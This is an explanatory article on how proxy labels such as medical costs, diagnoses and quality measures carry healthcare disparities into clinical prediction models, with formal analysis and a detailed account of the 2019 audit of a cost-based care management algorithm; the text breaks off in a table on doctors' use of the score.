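# How Flawed Quality Measures and Proxy Labels Carry Healthcare Disparities into AI Models

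## Labels, proxies and quality measures in health care

Hospitals, insurers and public health systems use statistical models to predict which patients will fall ill, return to hospital or need extra help. Developers build these models from the records of past patients, but the records seldom contain what developers care about most, such as how sick a person was or how much care that person needed. The models instead learn to predict proxies, such as diagnosis codes, bills, readmissions or whether a quality target was met. If a proxy tracks illness less closely in one group of patients than in another, the model reproduces that difference wherever a hospital uses it. The model can still pass its accuracy tests, because the tests usually rely on the same kind of record.

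### How a model learns from past cases

Most clinical prediction models learn from a table with one row for each past patient. Some columns hold the inputs, called features, such as age, blood pressure, earlier diagnoses or an X-ray image. One column holds the label, the recorded value that the model has to predict. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call this "reference class forecasting" and explain that the model estimates a person's risk from how often the outcome occurred among other people with similar features. They point out that an individual's risk can't be measured directly, as blood pressure can, and that a different choice of features gives the same person a different risk.

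*Bias in medical AI* lists death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, length of stay and diagnosis as common labels. It adds that developers treat these values as "ground truth" even though a diagnosis is one clinician's judgment. Labels can be biased whether they come from specialists who interpret an image, instruments that detect a raised level of a heart protein, other algorithms, or calculations from a stand-in quantity, all sources listed in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations.

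Nothing in the training procedure checks the label against the patient's actual condition. Suppose two people each have an early bowel tumour. The first has a positive stool test, a colonoscopy finds the tumour, and a clinician enters a cancer code. Nobody offers the second person a test, so their record has no code. A developer who later labels the records for "bowel cancer diagnosed within two years" will give the first patient a 1 and the second a 0. The second patient then counts as healthy during training, and the model predicts a lower risk for everyone who shares the typical features of such patients, such as few clinic visits or a certain postcode.

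The intended outcome is what the designers want to know or improve, and in this example it is whether a person has cancer. The label is whether a diagnosis code appears in the record. A proxy is a recorded quantity that someone uses in place of the intended outcome, so the diagnosis code is a proxy for the disease as well as a label. (Computer scientists also use "proxy" for an input that gives away a person's group, as a first name often gives away gender. That is a separate idea.)

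Some proxies are less obvious than a missing code. Intensive care units might use a model of mortality to help judge whether further treatment is futile. Paulus and Kent note that such a model is meant to predict the chance of death under ideal care, but the records show deaths under the care that patients received. If some hospitals treat less aggressively, the kinds of patients they see will look more likely to die, and the model could support withdrawing care from them earlier. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, give hospital admissions as another poor proxy, because people who struggle to reach or afford a hospital are admitted less often and so appear less ill. The best-known case is an algorithm that used future health costs as a proxy for health needs.

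### Disparity, label bias and calibration

A disparity is a difference between groups in care or health that differences in need do not explain. Older people have more cataract operations than younger people because they need more, so that difference is not a disparity. If two groups have equally bad cataracts and surgeons operate on one group twice as often, that difference is a disparity.

Unequal screening is also a disparity, and it can get into a label. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 50 of whom have a bowel tumour. Screening reaches most people in the first district but fewer in the second, so doctors diagnose 40 of the 50 in the first and only 20 in the second. A model that fits these records well will put the average risk at 4% in the first district and 2% in the second, although the true figure is 5% in both. This is label bias, a gap between the label and the intended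 outcome that differs systematically between groups. If doctors had missed ten tumours in each district, the model would underestimate everyone's risk, but it would not rank one district below the other.

Around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension have no diagnosis, according to figures cited in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians test some patients more often than others, sometimes because those patients are at higher risk and sometimes because of sex, ethnicity or income. Models that learn from routine records therefore underestimate risk in the groups that clinicians test less. They can also overestimate risk. Paulus and Kent note that recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer are inflated in affluent communities, where people have more tests. A model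 that directs screening to places with high recorded rates could send even more of it to those communities, and the new diagnoses would seem to confirm the model's predictions.

Models are commonly tested for calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed outcomes. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should go on to have the outcome. Developers can check this across all patients or within one group. But "observed" normally means "recorded". In the second district, the predicted and recorded rates are both 2%, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and it would still be if the developers held back half of the residents as a test set. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a systematic label error is undetectable when the test data contain the same error. Detecting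 it requires knowledge from outside the data about how the labels were produced.

### What quality measures are

Many values that could serve as labels are recorded to judge the quality of care. A quality measure is a standardised number for that purpose, such as the share of patients readmitted within 30 days. CMS's *Quality Measures*, a page from the US agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, defines them as tools for quantifying the processes, outcomes, patient perceptions and organisational structures associated with high-quality care.

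The usual classification comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian. AHRQ's *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US government's agency for research on health care quality, sets it out with examples:

| Type | What it captures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The capacity to give good care | Ratio of providers to patients; use of electronic records |
| Process | What providers do for patients | Share of people who have a mammogram; share of people with diabetes whose blood sugar is tested and controlled |
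| Outcome | What happens to patients' health | Deaths after surgery; infections caught in hospital |

Measures of cost and patient experience are later additions, as AHRQ's *Organizing Quality Measures by Type* notes.

Most of the quality measures that the public sees are process measures, which record whether something was done but not whether it helped. Outcome measures record what happened to patients' health, but AHRQ cautions that an outcome has many causes and that providers control only some of them. Analysts therefore use risk adjustment, a statistical correction for differences between patients, such as how ill they were to begin with. AHRQ describes the science behind it as still evolving.

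There is disagreement about how far the correction should go. In 2026 the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private body that maintains a widely used set of measures, extended its measure of emergency department use to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Commenters warned that the measure would unfairly disadvantage plans with poorer or more rural members unless it accounted for factors such as income and education. According to its *HEDIS® Measurement Year 2027 Post-Public Comment Summary Report*, NCQA refused to make the adjustment because it held that plans should provide the same level of care to all patients. Both positions have merit, since an unadjusted measure can mark a plan down for a shortage of local clinics, while adjustment can make worse results for poor patients look normal.

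The content of a quality measure depends to a fair degree on what health plans can count, and a measure can be met while care falls short. In bowel cancer screening, a patient who returns a stool test counts as screened. Patients who test positive need a colonoscopy, but NCQA (2026) reports that many never have one. For 2027 it added a separate measure of follow-up within 180 days. Some commenters doubted that health plans could obtain the test results in a usable form, and NCQA conceded that reporting may be limited at first. NCQA also dropped follow-up from a new measure of syphilis screening in pregnancy, partly because laboratory data were too patchy. A new diabetes measure will count whether patients use a continuous glucose monitor, but NCQA has deferred the question of what the monitors show.

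### Who computes them, and why developers reuse them

NCQA's Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set (HEDIS) has more than 90 measures, and more than 235 million people belong to plans that report them, according to NCQA's *HEDIS and Performance Measurement*. The plans submit the data and auditors check the results. For hospitals, CMS does much of the calculation itself. It also pays an outside body to endorse measures and advise on them before its programmes adopt them, as CMS (2026) reported to Congress.

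Quality measures affect how much Medicare pays hospitals and insurers. Since October 2012, US law has required the government to cut Medicare payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. The measure is a ratio of predicted to expected unplanned readmissions, according to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. Since the 2019 fiscal year, CMS has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar proportion of patients who qualify for both Medicare and full Medicaid benefits, according to HHS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, so the programme makes some allowance for poverty. Private Medicare plans receive public Star Ratings, which help people choose a plan and also determine insurers' bonus payments. Each rating uses up to 43 measures, according to CTeL's *Medicare Advantage (MA) Star Ratings*. Hospitals and plans use the same figures to find and fix weaknesses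 in their own care.

These measures are convenient labels for developers because their definitions are already written and are the same everywhere. ODPHP's *Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set (HEDIS)*, a US government page, describes the HEDIS measures as specific enough to allow comparisons between plans and lists their source as insurance claims and other existing records. Such a label costs almost nothing, whereas assessing need directly would mean paying clinicians to examine patients or read their charts. Readmission is also attractive because a hospital that faces a penalty has a financial reason to want it predicted.

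A developer who turns a quality measure into a label is using something designed to describe a hospital or health plan to describe one patient. The developer keeps the event underlying the measure, such as whether a patient was readmitted within 30 days, but drops the risk adjustment and peer comparison, which apply only to the hospital's overall rate. A measure that is good enough for comparing hospitals may be a poor guide to which patients need help. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which was piloted on readmission models, asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

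### Other faults in the data

Discussions of bias in medical AI more often concern who is in the data than how the data are labeled. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications and coded each source of bias they described. Data representation made up 38% of the coded sources, and label or annotation bias made up 19%. These percentages reflect what researchers write about and don't measure how much harm each source causes.

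Underrepresentation means that the training data contain too few patients from a group, so the model's estimates for that group are unstable or rely on patterns from the majority. Inputs can also be wrong for a group. Kulkarni and Visweswaran note that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, differ in accuracy between racial groups because of differences in skin, and these errors carry into any model that uses the readings. Paulus and Kent argue that developers can generally find both faults by checking the model's performance separately in each group, and can often repair them with separate models or a term for group membership. Under label bias, however, the label does not mean the same thing in every group, so this check is unreliable.

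More data will often help with underrepresentation. It will also help with random label errors, such as occasional typing mistakes that affect all patients equally, because with enough cases the model can still find the right pattern. Label bias, however, does not average out. If the second district had a million residents and the same poor screening, doctors would diagnose 20,000 of 50,000 tumours, and the model would produce a very precise estimate of 2% when the true rate was 5%. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that researchers often assume label errors are of the harmless, random kind.

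Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the two faults experimentally in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*. They corrupted a set of chest X-ray training data in different ways, trained a classifier on it, and left the test data unchanged. They then measured the gap between men and women in the share of diseased X-rays that the classifier caught.

| Change to the training data | Gap between men and women |
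|---|---|
| None | 1 percentage point |
| All women removed | 6 points |
| A fifth of women's diseased X-rays relabelled as healthy | 9 points |
| All of women's diseased X-rays relabelled as healthy | 48 points |

Mislabelling a fifth of the women's diseased X-rays thus did slightly more damage than leaving women out. The classifier was not given the patient's sex, but sex can be inferred almost perfectly from the images, so it could apply the false labels to women alone. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that, with a fifth of the labels wrong, a disadvantaged group may be better off outside the training data. The evidence for this is weaker. The gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, but most of those differences were well within the variation between repeated runs, and in the chest X-rays it was still better to include women. The errors were also artificial, since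 the researchers flipped a fixed share of labels at random, which is not how doctors miss diagnoses.

The experiment does not show that representation is unimportant. Petersen and colleagues cite another chest X-ray study, by Larrazabal and colleagues, in which classifiers performed better for each sex when the training data included more patients of that sex. Petersen and colleagues recommend adding patients where a group is underrepresented, and changing the target variable or obtaining more accurate labels where the label is biased. As an example, they cite a dermatology study in which Daneshjou and colleagues greatly reduced the difference in performance between skin colours by training further on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

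## How a flawed label passes into a model: the formal account

In the example of the two screening districts, the model predicted a bowel cancer risk of 4% in one district and 2% in the other, although the true rate was 5% in both. A few lines of algebra show why a model reproduces a gap like this, and when it doesn't.

### What a well-trained model predicts

Write Y* for the intended outcome, Y for the label and e for the error in the label, so that

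Y = Y* + e

In the screening example, Y* is 1 for a person with a tumour and 0 for anyone else. The error e is −1 for a person whose tumour the doctors missed and 0 for everyone else. The average error is −1 percentage point in the first district and −3 points in the second.

Let X stand for everything about a patient that the model can use. A common training rule picks the predictions with the smallest average squared distance from the labels. Among patients who share the same X, the number that achieves this is their average label, which statisticians write as E[Y | X], the expected value of Y given X. The standard rule for yes-or-no labels leads to the same number. A flexible model with plenty of data will come close to it. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

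E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[e | X]

The first term on the right is the quantity the developers want to know. The second is the average label error among patients who resemble this one. The training data contain only the sum of the two, so the model cannot separate them.

The harm from label errors depends on E[e | X]. This term is zero for random errors, which raise the label as often as they lower it in every kind of patient. Missed diagnoses, however, can only lower the label. If doctors miss a fifth of the tumours in every kind of patient, the model will predict four fifths of each person's true risk, but it will still rank patients correctly by risk.

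The ranking goes wrong when the average error differs between groups of patients, because the model treats that difference as a real difference in risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warned early on that health data measure both labels and inputs imperfectly, so models can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

### Why good calibration hides the problem

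Suppose a label for health need is correct on average in group A but is 0.3 units too low on average in group B. If a model is perfectly calibrated to this label in both groups, patients with a score of 2 have an average label of 2 in each group. After correcting for the label's error, their average need is 2 in group A and 2.3 in group B, so patients in group B are sicker on average than patients in group A with the same score.

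The same subtraction works for any model. If a model is calibrated on the label, then at each score the average intended outcome equals the score minus the average label error. Unless that error is zero, a model perfectly calibrated on the label is miscalibrated on the intended outcome, and if the error differs between groups, so does the miscalibration. A 2019 audit found this pattern in a commercial algorithm that used health costs as the label. Autor (2025) reproduces part of the audit in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this form of bias harder to detect than others.

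Fairness rules have the same problem when developers apply them to the label. Equalised odds, a well-known rule, requires a model to catch the same share of cases in each group and raise the same share of false alarms. But developers count cases by the label, which leaves out anyone whose illness nobody recorded. Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, in *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors*, show that imposing equalised odds may increase discrimination when the label contains measurement error.

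### Why removing race does not prevent it

A developer might hope that a model without race as an input could not learn an error that depends on race. The algebra shows how far this works. Keep the label that reads 0.3 too low in group B, and suppose the error doesn't otherwise depend on X. The average error for a patient is then

E[e | X] = −0.3 × (probability that a patient with these inputs belongs to group B)

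The model lowers a patient's score by 0.27 if the other inputs imply a 90% probability of belonging to group B, and by 0.03 if they imply a 10% probability. Everyone's score falls by the same 0.15, leaving the ranking unchanged, only when the inputs carry no information about group. Medical records usually contain a good deal of such information, in postcodes, insurance types and patterns of past care.

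The label-flipping experiments by Ceccon and colleagues support this account. They measured how well the other inputs predicted a person's group, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Chest X-rays, where the false labels opened a large gap between men and women, scored 0.998 for sex. A set of employment records and a set of criminal records each scored below 0.7 for ethnicity. In these two datasets, the gap did not change significantly even when the researchers flipped every positive label in the disadvantaged group. The classifier found fewer positive cases in both groups, as the formula predicts when a model cannot distinguish them.

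Adding race as an input can widen the disparity that a flawed label causes. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained models to predict medical spending on synthetic insurance data that imitate 48,784 patient-years of real records. When the models did not use race, Black patients had lower spending than white patients with the same risk score, but more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at spending might conclude that the model overestimated Black patients' spending and add race to correct it. Adding race evened out spending at the referral cut-off but widened the gap in chronic conditions. In terms of the formula, the model could now apply the whole label error to the group it affected.

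When the label is biased, adding a term for group membership to a model improves its prediction of the wrong quantity. Mhasawade and colleagues had to assume, however, that the count of chronic conditions was unbiased. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap in illness would be larger than the one the study measured.

### How scarce places magnify a small error

Hospitals often use risk scores to fill a fixed number of places in a programme. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same distribution of need, a normal distribution (bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals need in group A and is 0.3 lower than need in group B. The model predicts the proxy perfectly, and the programme takes the patients with the highest scores.

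With places for the top 3% of all patients, the cut-off falls at a score of about 1.75. A patient in group A gets in with a need of 1.75, and 4.0% of the group are above that level. A patient in group B has to have a need of 2.05, and only 2.0% do. The same calculation for other programme sizes gives:

| Places for | Cut-off score | Chosen from A | Chosen from B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
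| 50% of patients | −0.15 | 56% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 12.6% | 7.4% | 1.7 |
| 3% | 1.75 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 2.2 |

The label error is 0.3 in every row, but the ratio grows as places become scarcer. Near the middle of a bell curve, moving the cut-off by 0.3 excludes a modest share of the people above it. The same move excludes a large share in the tail, where there are few people above the cut-off to begin with. Without the error, 3% of each group would enter the smaller programme. With it, about one in every 100 members of group B loses a place, which is about a third of the group's places. In the programme for half of all patients, group B loses only about an eighth of its places, but that is about six in every 100 members, so the larger programme wrongly excludes more people.

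The example assumes that need follows a bell curve. If the number of patients fell off more slowly at high levels of need, as an exponential curve does, the ratio would stay the same however few places there were. The example also assumes perfect prediction, and a weaker model can produce a larger disparity. Suppose the inputs reveal each patient's group but explain only a quarter of the variation in need within each group. The scores then have half the spread, while the error is still 0.3. With places for 3% of patients, the programme would take about 4.8% of group A and 1.2% of group B, a ratio of four to one.

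### When fewer inputs give better predictions

Developers commonly give a model every input they have, on the reasoning that useful information will help and useless information will do no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves that this can fail when the label is a proxy. The theorem compares a model that uses the inputs X with one that uses X and an additional input Z. Both predict the average label for each kind of patient, and the comparison concerns their squared error on the intended outcome. In simplified notation, adding Z changes that error by

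V − 2C

V is the variance that Z adds to the predictions among patients with the same X. C is the covariance between those predictions and the intended outcome among the same patients, so it is positive when Z moves the predictions in the right direction. If C is zero or negative and Z changes the predictions at all, the model predicts the intended outcome better without Z. The theorem requires only that the outcome and the label have finite variance, but it describes models that have fully learned the average label and does not account for the noise of a small sample.

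A corollary gives a simpler test for a single input that enters the prediction linearly. Developers should leave the input out if, among otherwise similar patients, it rises with the label and falls with the intended outcome, or the reverse. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In this linear case, V − 2C is positive whenever the input's true slope is less than half the slope the model learned from the label, so an input can do harm even when the two slopes have the same sign. When the label differs from the intended outcome only by independent noise, the paper confirms the usual view that more information helps.

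*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses arrests, which courts treat as a proxy for crime, as its main illustration. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. A model that predicts arrests will still rate that person as the higher risk, because heavy policing leads to more arrests. A medical version would compare two patients who had equal bills last year, one of whom lives far from any clinic. That patient was probably sicker, because people who live far away tend to get less care for the same illness, but a model that predicts next year's bills will give that patient a lower score because of the distance.

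The health-care test used the same synthetic data as Mhasawade and colleagues. The researchers trained two models to predict future medical costs, one on 150 inputs covering demographics, current health and past spending, and the other on only the 128 inputs for current health. They ranked patients by each model and counted how many of the top-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For every programme size they tried, ranking by the 128-input model put more of these high-need patients, and more Black patients, in the programme.

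This result is useful because accuracy and equity both improved without a new label. But it comes from one synthetic dataset, and the researchers removed 22 inputs at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the harm. The rule is also hard to apply, because developers can calculate how an input relates to the label but usually can't observe how it relates to the intended outcome. When the researchers tested their arrest model on 25,918 real felony cases, they had to simulate the true offending, and which model performed better depended on what they assumed about neighbourhoods and crime. They suggest measuring the true outcome in a sample of people where possible, even if the sample is too small to train a model on.

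### Error bounds and a Bayesian remedy

For linear regression it is possible to say how large the damage is. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, begin with β, the set of weights that a regression would give the inputs if it could train on the intended outcome. They then split the label error into parts:

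e = Xα + γY* + r

The term Xα is error that goes with the inputs, such as lower bills in a particular postcode. The term γY* is error that grows or shrinks with the outcome itself, and r is a remainder unrelated to either. (The paper defines e with the opposite sign, but its formulas hold for label minus intended outcome, as here.) A regression trained on the label arrives at the weights

(1 + γ)β + α

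instead of β. If bills capture 80% of every patient's need, then γ is −0.2 and α is zero, and all the weights shrink by a fifth without changing anyone's rank. If bills are lower in one postcode at the same level of need, α is negative for that postcode and the model marks its residents down.

The researchers derive two consequences from this. First, the model's errors on the intended outcome are correlated with the inputs, so it is systematically wrong about identifiable kinds of patient. Second, its mean squared error on the intended outcome exceeds that of a regression trained on that outcome by at least the average square of the unwanted part of its predictions, X(γβ + α). The results require that no input is an exact combination of the others and that the averages involved exist. They do not require the true relationship to be linear, because β is the best linear fit.

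The bound also shows that a serious bias can add little to the overall error. In the example with two groups, the unwanted part is −0.3 for half of the patients and zero for the rest, so its average square is 0.045, compared with a variance of 1 for need. A developer could easily overlook an increase that small, yet the bias gives group A twice as many places as group B when only 3% of patients get one.

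Mikhaeil and colleagues propose modeling the error explicitly with a hierarchical Bayesian measurement model, which treats each patient's intended outcome as unknown. One part of the model describes how the outcome depends on the inputs, and another describes how the outcome turns into a label. The label data alone are not enough to estimate both parts. In their version of the arrest example, the data determine only the sum α + βγ, where α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, β is the relation between policing and crime, and γ is the effect of crime on arrests. Many combinations of the three fit the data equally well, so the researcher has to supply outside knowledge in the form of priors, which are statements of the values a parameter may plausibly take.

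The researchers tested this on diabetes, using a US national survey that asks people whether they have been diagnosed and also measures their blood sugar. Outside estimates suggest that 29% of uninsured people with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured people with diabetes. The measurement model assumed that uninsured people must be more severely ill before they are diagnosed, and the researchers set the size of that difference to match the two estimates. They trained this model and two ordinary regressions on the diagnoses, then compared the predictions with the blood test results. Both regressions underestimated risk, and the one that included insurance status performed worst for the uninsured. The measurement model came close to the true risk in both groups and performed about as well as a regression trained on the true outcome.

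Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, which again shows how poorly it reflects the problem. The conditions were also favourable, because good published estimates of undiagnosed diabetes existed for nearly the same years as the survey. In the simulated arrest example, the researchers centred their strongest priors on the true values, and the systematic errors returned when they deliberately supplied a wrong value for the relation between neighbourhood and crime. Most health labels lack estimates as good as those for diabetes, and for them the method is more useful for testing how much the predictions change under different assumptions. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) describes an alternative that requires finding additional proxies that the source of the bias does not affect.

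The measurement model also needs each patient's group as an input. When Mikhaeil and colleagues removed neighbourhood from the arrest model, its errors became correlated with neighbourhood again. Dropping neighbourhood from an ordinary regression did not remove the correlation either, so the kitchen-sink rule can improve accuracy and still leave a disparity. Including group membership conflicts with the common wish, and sometimes the legal duty, to keep protected characteristics out of decisions. Mikhaeil and colleagues do not resolve this conflict, which they say needs legal and political judgment.

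### Other ways a label can fail

So far the error has been a matter of measurement, but a label can mislead even when the hospital records it correctly. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, drew up a causal diagram of the steps by which inputs, human decisions, outcomes and labels affect one another. They based it on real cases and looked for counterexamples to test it. The diagram yields five faults, which the following hospital examples illustrate:

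| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the intended outcome | Equally sick patients run up lower bills if they live far from a clinic |
| Intervention effects | Past care changed the outcome | Nurses phoned high-risk patients after discharge, fewer of them returned, and they now look low-risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is on record only for people who received a certain decision | Only patients whom a doctor sent for a biopsy have a biopsy result |
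| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on patients' characteristics, so some groups have fewer recorded outcomes | Doctors sent fewer patients from one group for biopsy |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | Surgeons avoided operating on frail patients, who were also more likely to die |

Measurement error can occur in any prediction task, but the other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone records it, as most medical decisions do. They also combine, so correcting measurement error alone may not be enough. For example, a biopsy result may be a very accurate label for the patients who have one, but a model trained on those patients may still misjudge people whom doctors never referred for a biopsy.

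Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into measurement, which turns the available data into an estimate of the intended outcome, and prediction, which trains a model to forecast that estimate. Tests on patients held back from training check only the prediction step. Developers who simply use last year's bills as the label are still making a measurement assumption, that bills are equivalent to need.

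Mhasawade and colleagues examine measurement error that depends on group, and what a fairness test on a proxy can establish. When medical bills stand in for illness, they call the bills an unbiased proxy if a patient's group affects them only through illness, and a biased proxy if equally ill patients have different bills because of their group. A developer might test whether patients with the same score have the same average label in both groups. If the proxy is unbiased in this sense, failing the test proves that the model would also fail it on illness itself. Passing proves less, because noise in the proxy can mask a difference. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed a smaller gap.

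When the proxy is biased, a model that passes the test will generally be uneven on illness. This conclusion needs further assumptions, chiefly that separate effects do not happen to cancel out, and Mhasawade and colleagues have not fully formalised them. Their approach also requires at least one unbiased proxy for comparison. They leave open how to recognise a biased proxy without enough knowledge of how the data arose.

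### How decisions shape the next labels

Hospitals retrain models on newer records, some of which the earlier model has already influenced. Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the patient's costs while improving their health. If the next model also predicts costs, the enrolled patients will look needier than before, although they are healthier. Patients whom the first model did not select will not have received the programme's care or incurred its costs. The groups that started with more places could then keep them, and the new data would appear to justify that allocation.

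It is well established that decisions influence labels, but the feedback loop is an inference from that. Guerdan and colleagues' diagram covers a single round of decisions and leaves out feedback. Neither the kitchen-sink theorem nor the regression bounds address retraining.

The earlier programme for half of all patients, which took 56% of group A and 44% of group B, gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose that enrolment adds 0.5 to a patient's recorded label the following year through extra visits and tests, and that need stays equal in the two groups. The average label rises by 0.28 in group A and 0.22 in group B, so the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.36. If the next model applies that gap to everyone in group B, it will choose about 57% of A and 43% of B. After a few more rounds the gap settles at about 0.37, roughly a quarter larger than at the start. It would keep growing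 only if enrolment had a much stronger effect on the label.

Enrolment can also lower the label, as when the label is readmission and the programme prevents readmissions. An effect of the same size would then shrink the gap from 0.3 to about 0.25, and group B would gain some places in later rounds.

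## Audit of a deployed system: health costs used as a measure of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, reported label bias in a commercial algorithm that hospitals were already using to choose patients for extra care. They compared the algorithm's scores with patients' later costs and health. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker.

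### The programme and the score

Many large US health systems run care management programmes that offer patients with complex needs extra primary care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy algorithms to find those patients.

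The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identifies the algorithm in the study as Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, which covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Obermeyer explained in *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, a 2023 Commonwealth Fund podcast interview, that the hospital ran the algorithm three times a year. It automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent the primary care doctor some background and asked whether the programme would help. It did not consider anyone below the 55th percentile.

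Companies usually keep such algorithms secret. Outside researchers can sometimes show that a disparity exists, but without the training data and label they have to guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the hospital and had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, as well as the patients' later records. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

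The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, grouped by self-reported race. Because many patients appeared in more than one year, the sample contained 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. All the patients had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

### Same score, different health

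The researchers first counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, where the hospital put patients forward automatically, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

A count of illnesses doesn't measure their severity, so the researchers also looked at test results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The study did not compare deaths, but the researchers used published trials and long-term studies to estimate that gaps of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for diabetes.

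The programme went to patients with high scores and might have improved their health, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

Costs, by contrast, were similar for Black and White patients with similar scores. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore well calibrated on its label and, if anything, slightly underestimated Black patients' costs.

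The two results are consistent because equally ill patients did not have equal costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. The type of care also differed. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

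Comparing only average costs and scores would have hidden this. Black patients' average costs were 12% higher than White patients' ($8,442 against $7,540), and their average scores were slightly higher, but they had 58% more active chronic conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower spending. Even with insurance, poorer patients face obstacles to care such as transport, childcare and time off work, and in the United States poverty is correlated with race. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or mistrust. They cite a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The audit cannot separate these causes, but the label is biased whichever matters most.

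### How many places were at stake

Black patients made up 11.9% of the whole sample and 17.7% of the group that the hospital put forward automatically. Comparing only these two shares would have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

To estimate the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated a selection without the health gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

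This is the study's most quoted result, but it doesn't show what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which aren't available when an algorithm makes its predictions, and it swapped patients in only one direction. The models retrained in the study give a more realistic estimate.

### Retraining on three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on a random two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models used the same method, left out race and differed only in the label, which was total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

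| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The model then predicted costs less well, and the top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. It still accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which a care management programme has the best chance of reducing.

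All three models would have looked acceptable in an ordinary accuracy test, and the researchers note that the models' predictions were highly correlated. The choice of label affected who was in the top group much more than it affected how well the models performed. Because only the label changed in training, the experiment is stronger evidence about the cause of the disparity than the comparison of costs and illness alone.

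### What doctors did with the score

A doctor who knows the patient might correct a misleading score. To test this, the researchers compared the patients who entered the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with simulated groups of the same size.

| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
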